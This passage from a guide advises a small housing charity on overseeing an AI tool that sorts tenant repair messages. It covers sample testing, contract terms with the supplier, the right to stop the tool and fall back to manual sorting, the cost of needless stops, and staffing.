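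The third condition takes three hours and 20 minutes to check at two minutes a request. A tool with a 2% error rate would pass it 86% of the time, and one with a 9% error rate would pass about 2% of the time. Under the second condition, a tool that gets all 30 new messages right could still miss up to one danger in ten, by the rule of three, so somebody should read every message the tool marks routine for the first four weeks after the restart. At 170 messages a day, this takes 85 minutes daily.

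The coalition's template calls for agencies to "ensure no problem remains", but checking a sample cannot show this. The charity cannot insist on a full explanation either. Microsoft warns that an AI incident investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, and advises against waiting for certainty. If the supplier finds no cause, the charity can restart the tool for ordinary repairs while staff keep reading every message for dangers.

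### What to ask for in the contract

The charity has most influence over its supplier before it signs. Five terms would make the plan much easier to carry out:

| Term | What to ask for | What the charity can do if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Ten working days' notice of a new model or new settings, and same-day notice of urgent fixes | Run the ten test requests daily instead of weekly |
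| Incident contact | A person who answers the phone whenever the tool is in use | Make sure it can stop the tool without the supplier's help |
| Suspension without penalty | The right to stop at any time, with no fees while a fault keeps the tool off | Sign for a year at most, or pay monthly |
| Export of records | Inputs, outputs, times and versions as a spreadsheet within one working day, including after the contract ends | Save its own copy of every message and label each night |
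| Help with an investigation | A written account within five working days, and whether other customers have the same fault | Treat every stop as one without a known cause |

Several of these have precedents. The coalition's handbook says suppliers should submit a new fact sheet after a material change, and asks whether customers can stay on the current model. Virginia ODGA's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has agencies list the name, provider and version of any outside model a product uses. The California Department of General Services' *State Model Generative AI Special Provisions* give the state reasonable access to security logs. A charity has far less bargaining power than California, but it can point out that other customers already ask for such things.

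The charity should still choose its demands carefully. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A supplier may reasonably refuse to waive its fees when the charity stops the tool by mistake. The two could agree that the charity pays as usual and gets a refund if a fault is confirmed. *Contract clauses* also lists model clauses from several governments and organisations, which a charity without a lawyer can use as a starting point.

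If a contract lacks terms the charity needs, the best substitute is to keep it short, so that the charity can leave sooner. Public bodies often sign long contracts instead, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that those in one collection averaged seven years. Several small housing charities could also negotiate together, since a supplier that would ignore one of them may not want to lose them all.

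The charity should insist on being able to stop the tool and to access its own records. It may be able to stop the tool without the supplier's help. If tenants send messages through a form on the charity's website, a member of staff can redirect the form to a shared mailbox so that the tool receives no new messages. If every message goes to the supplier's system first and the supplier will not promise a way to bypass it, the charity should buy a different tool or keep sorting messages by hand.

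### Needless stops

Giving one manager the right to stop the tool will sometimes interrupt a service unnecessarily. Four needless one-day stops a year would take up about 104 hours of the charity's staff time and delay up to 560 requests, mostly by a day. The charity can tolerate this for the sake of finding a dangerous fault early, but only because it has a fallback. Virginia's higher threshold of "material harm" makes more sense for an agency that would have to stop paying benefits if it switched its system off.

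The rule on gas leaks could cause many more stops. In an earlier example, the tool missed two of the 40 gas leaks that tenants reported in a month. At that rate, it would have to stop about twice a month. Each stop would be justified, but repeating them would be wasteful. After the second stop, the charity should no longer rely on the tool to catch gas leaks. One person would read every message for signs of gas, and the tool would sort the messages that had none.

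A duty manager who is reprimanded for a needless stop will hesitate the next time, and so will her colleagues. She should have to write only one line in the log to explain her decision. If more than half of the stops in a quarter prove needless, the receiver should revise the examples in the escalation table.

### Too few people for the roles

The plan needs four named people, all of whom have other jobs. In a normal week, the sample takes an hour and 40 minutes and the log perhaps half an hour. The plan also includes monthly practice in sorting by hand. The charity does without several of Virginia's roles. It has no data scientist, so it may never learn why the tool failed. It has to take legal questions to its insurer or an outside adviser, and its director has to speak to the press.

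In an organisation with five employees, one person can be both the receiver and the duty manager. The organisation should still have a deputy and someone outside management whom staff can turn to. Two small charities could provide this for each other, as long as each tells its staff and tenants whom they would be contacting and protects their personal information.

Some organisations cannot provide even that at all hours. If nobody can respond within 15 minutes on a Sunday, the tool should not decide which repairs are urgent that day. The charity can print the gas emergency number above the message box on its form and send weekend messages to a repair contractor whose phone line is staffed.
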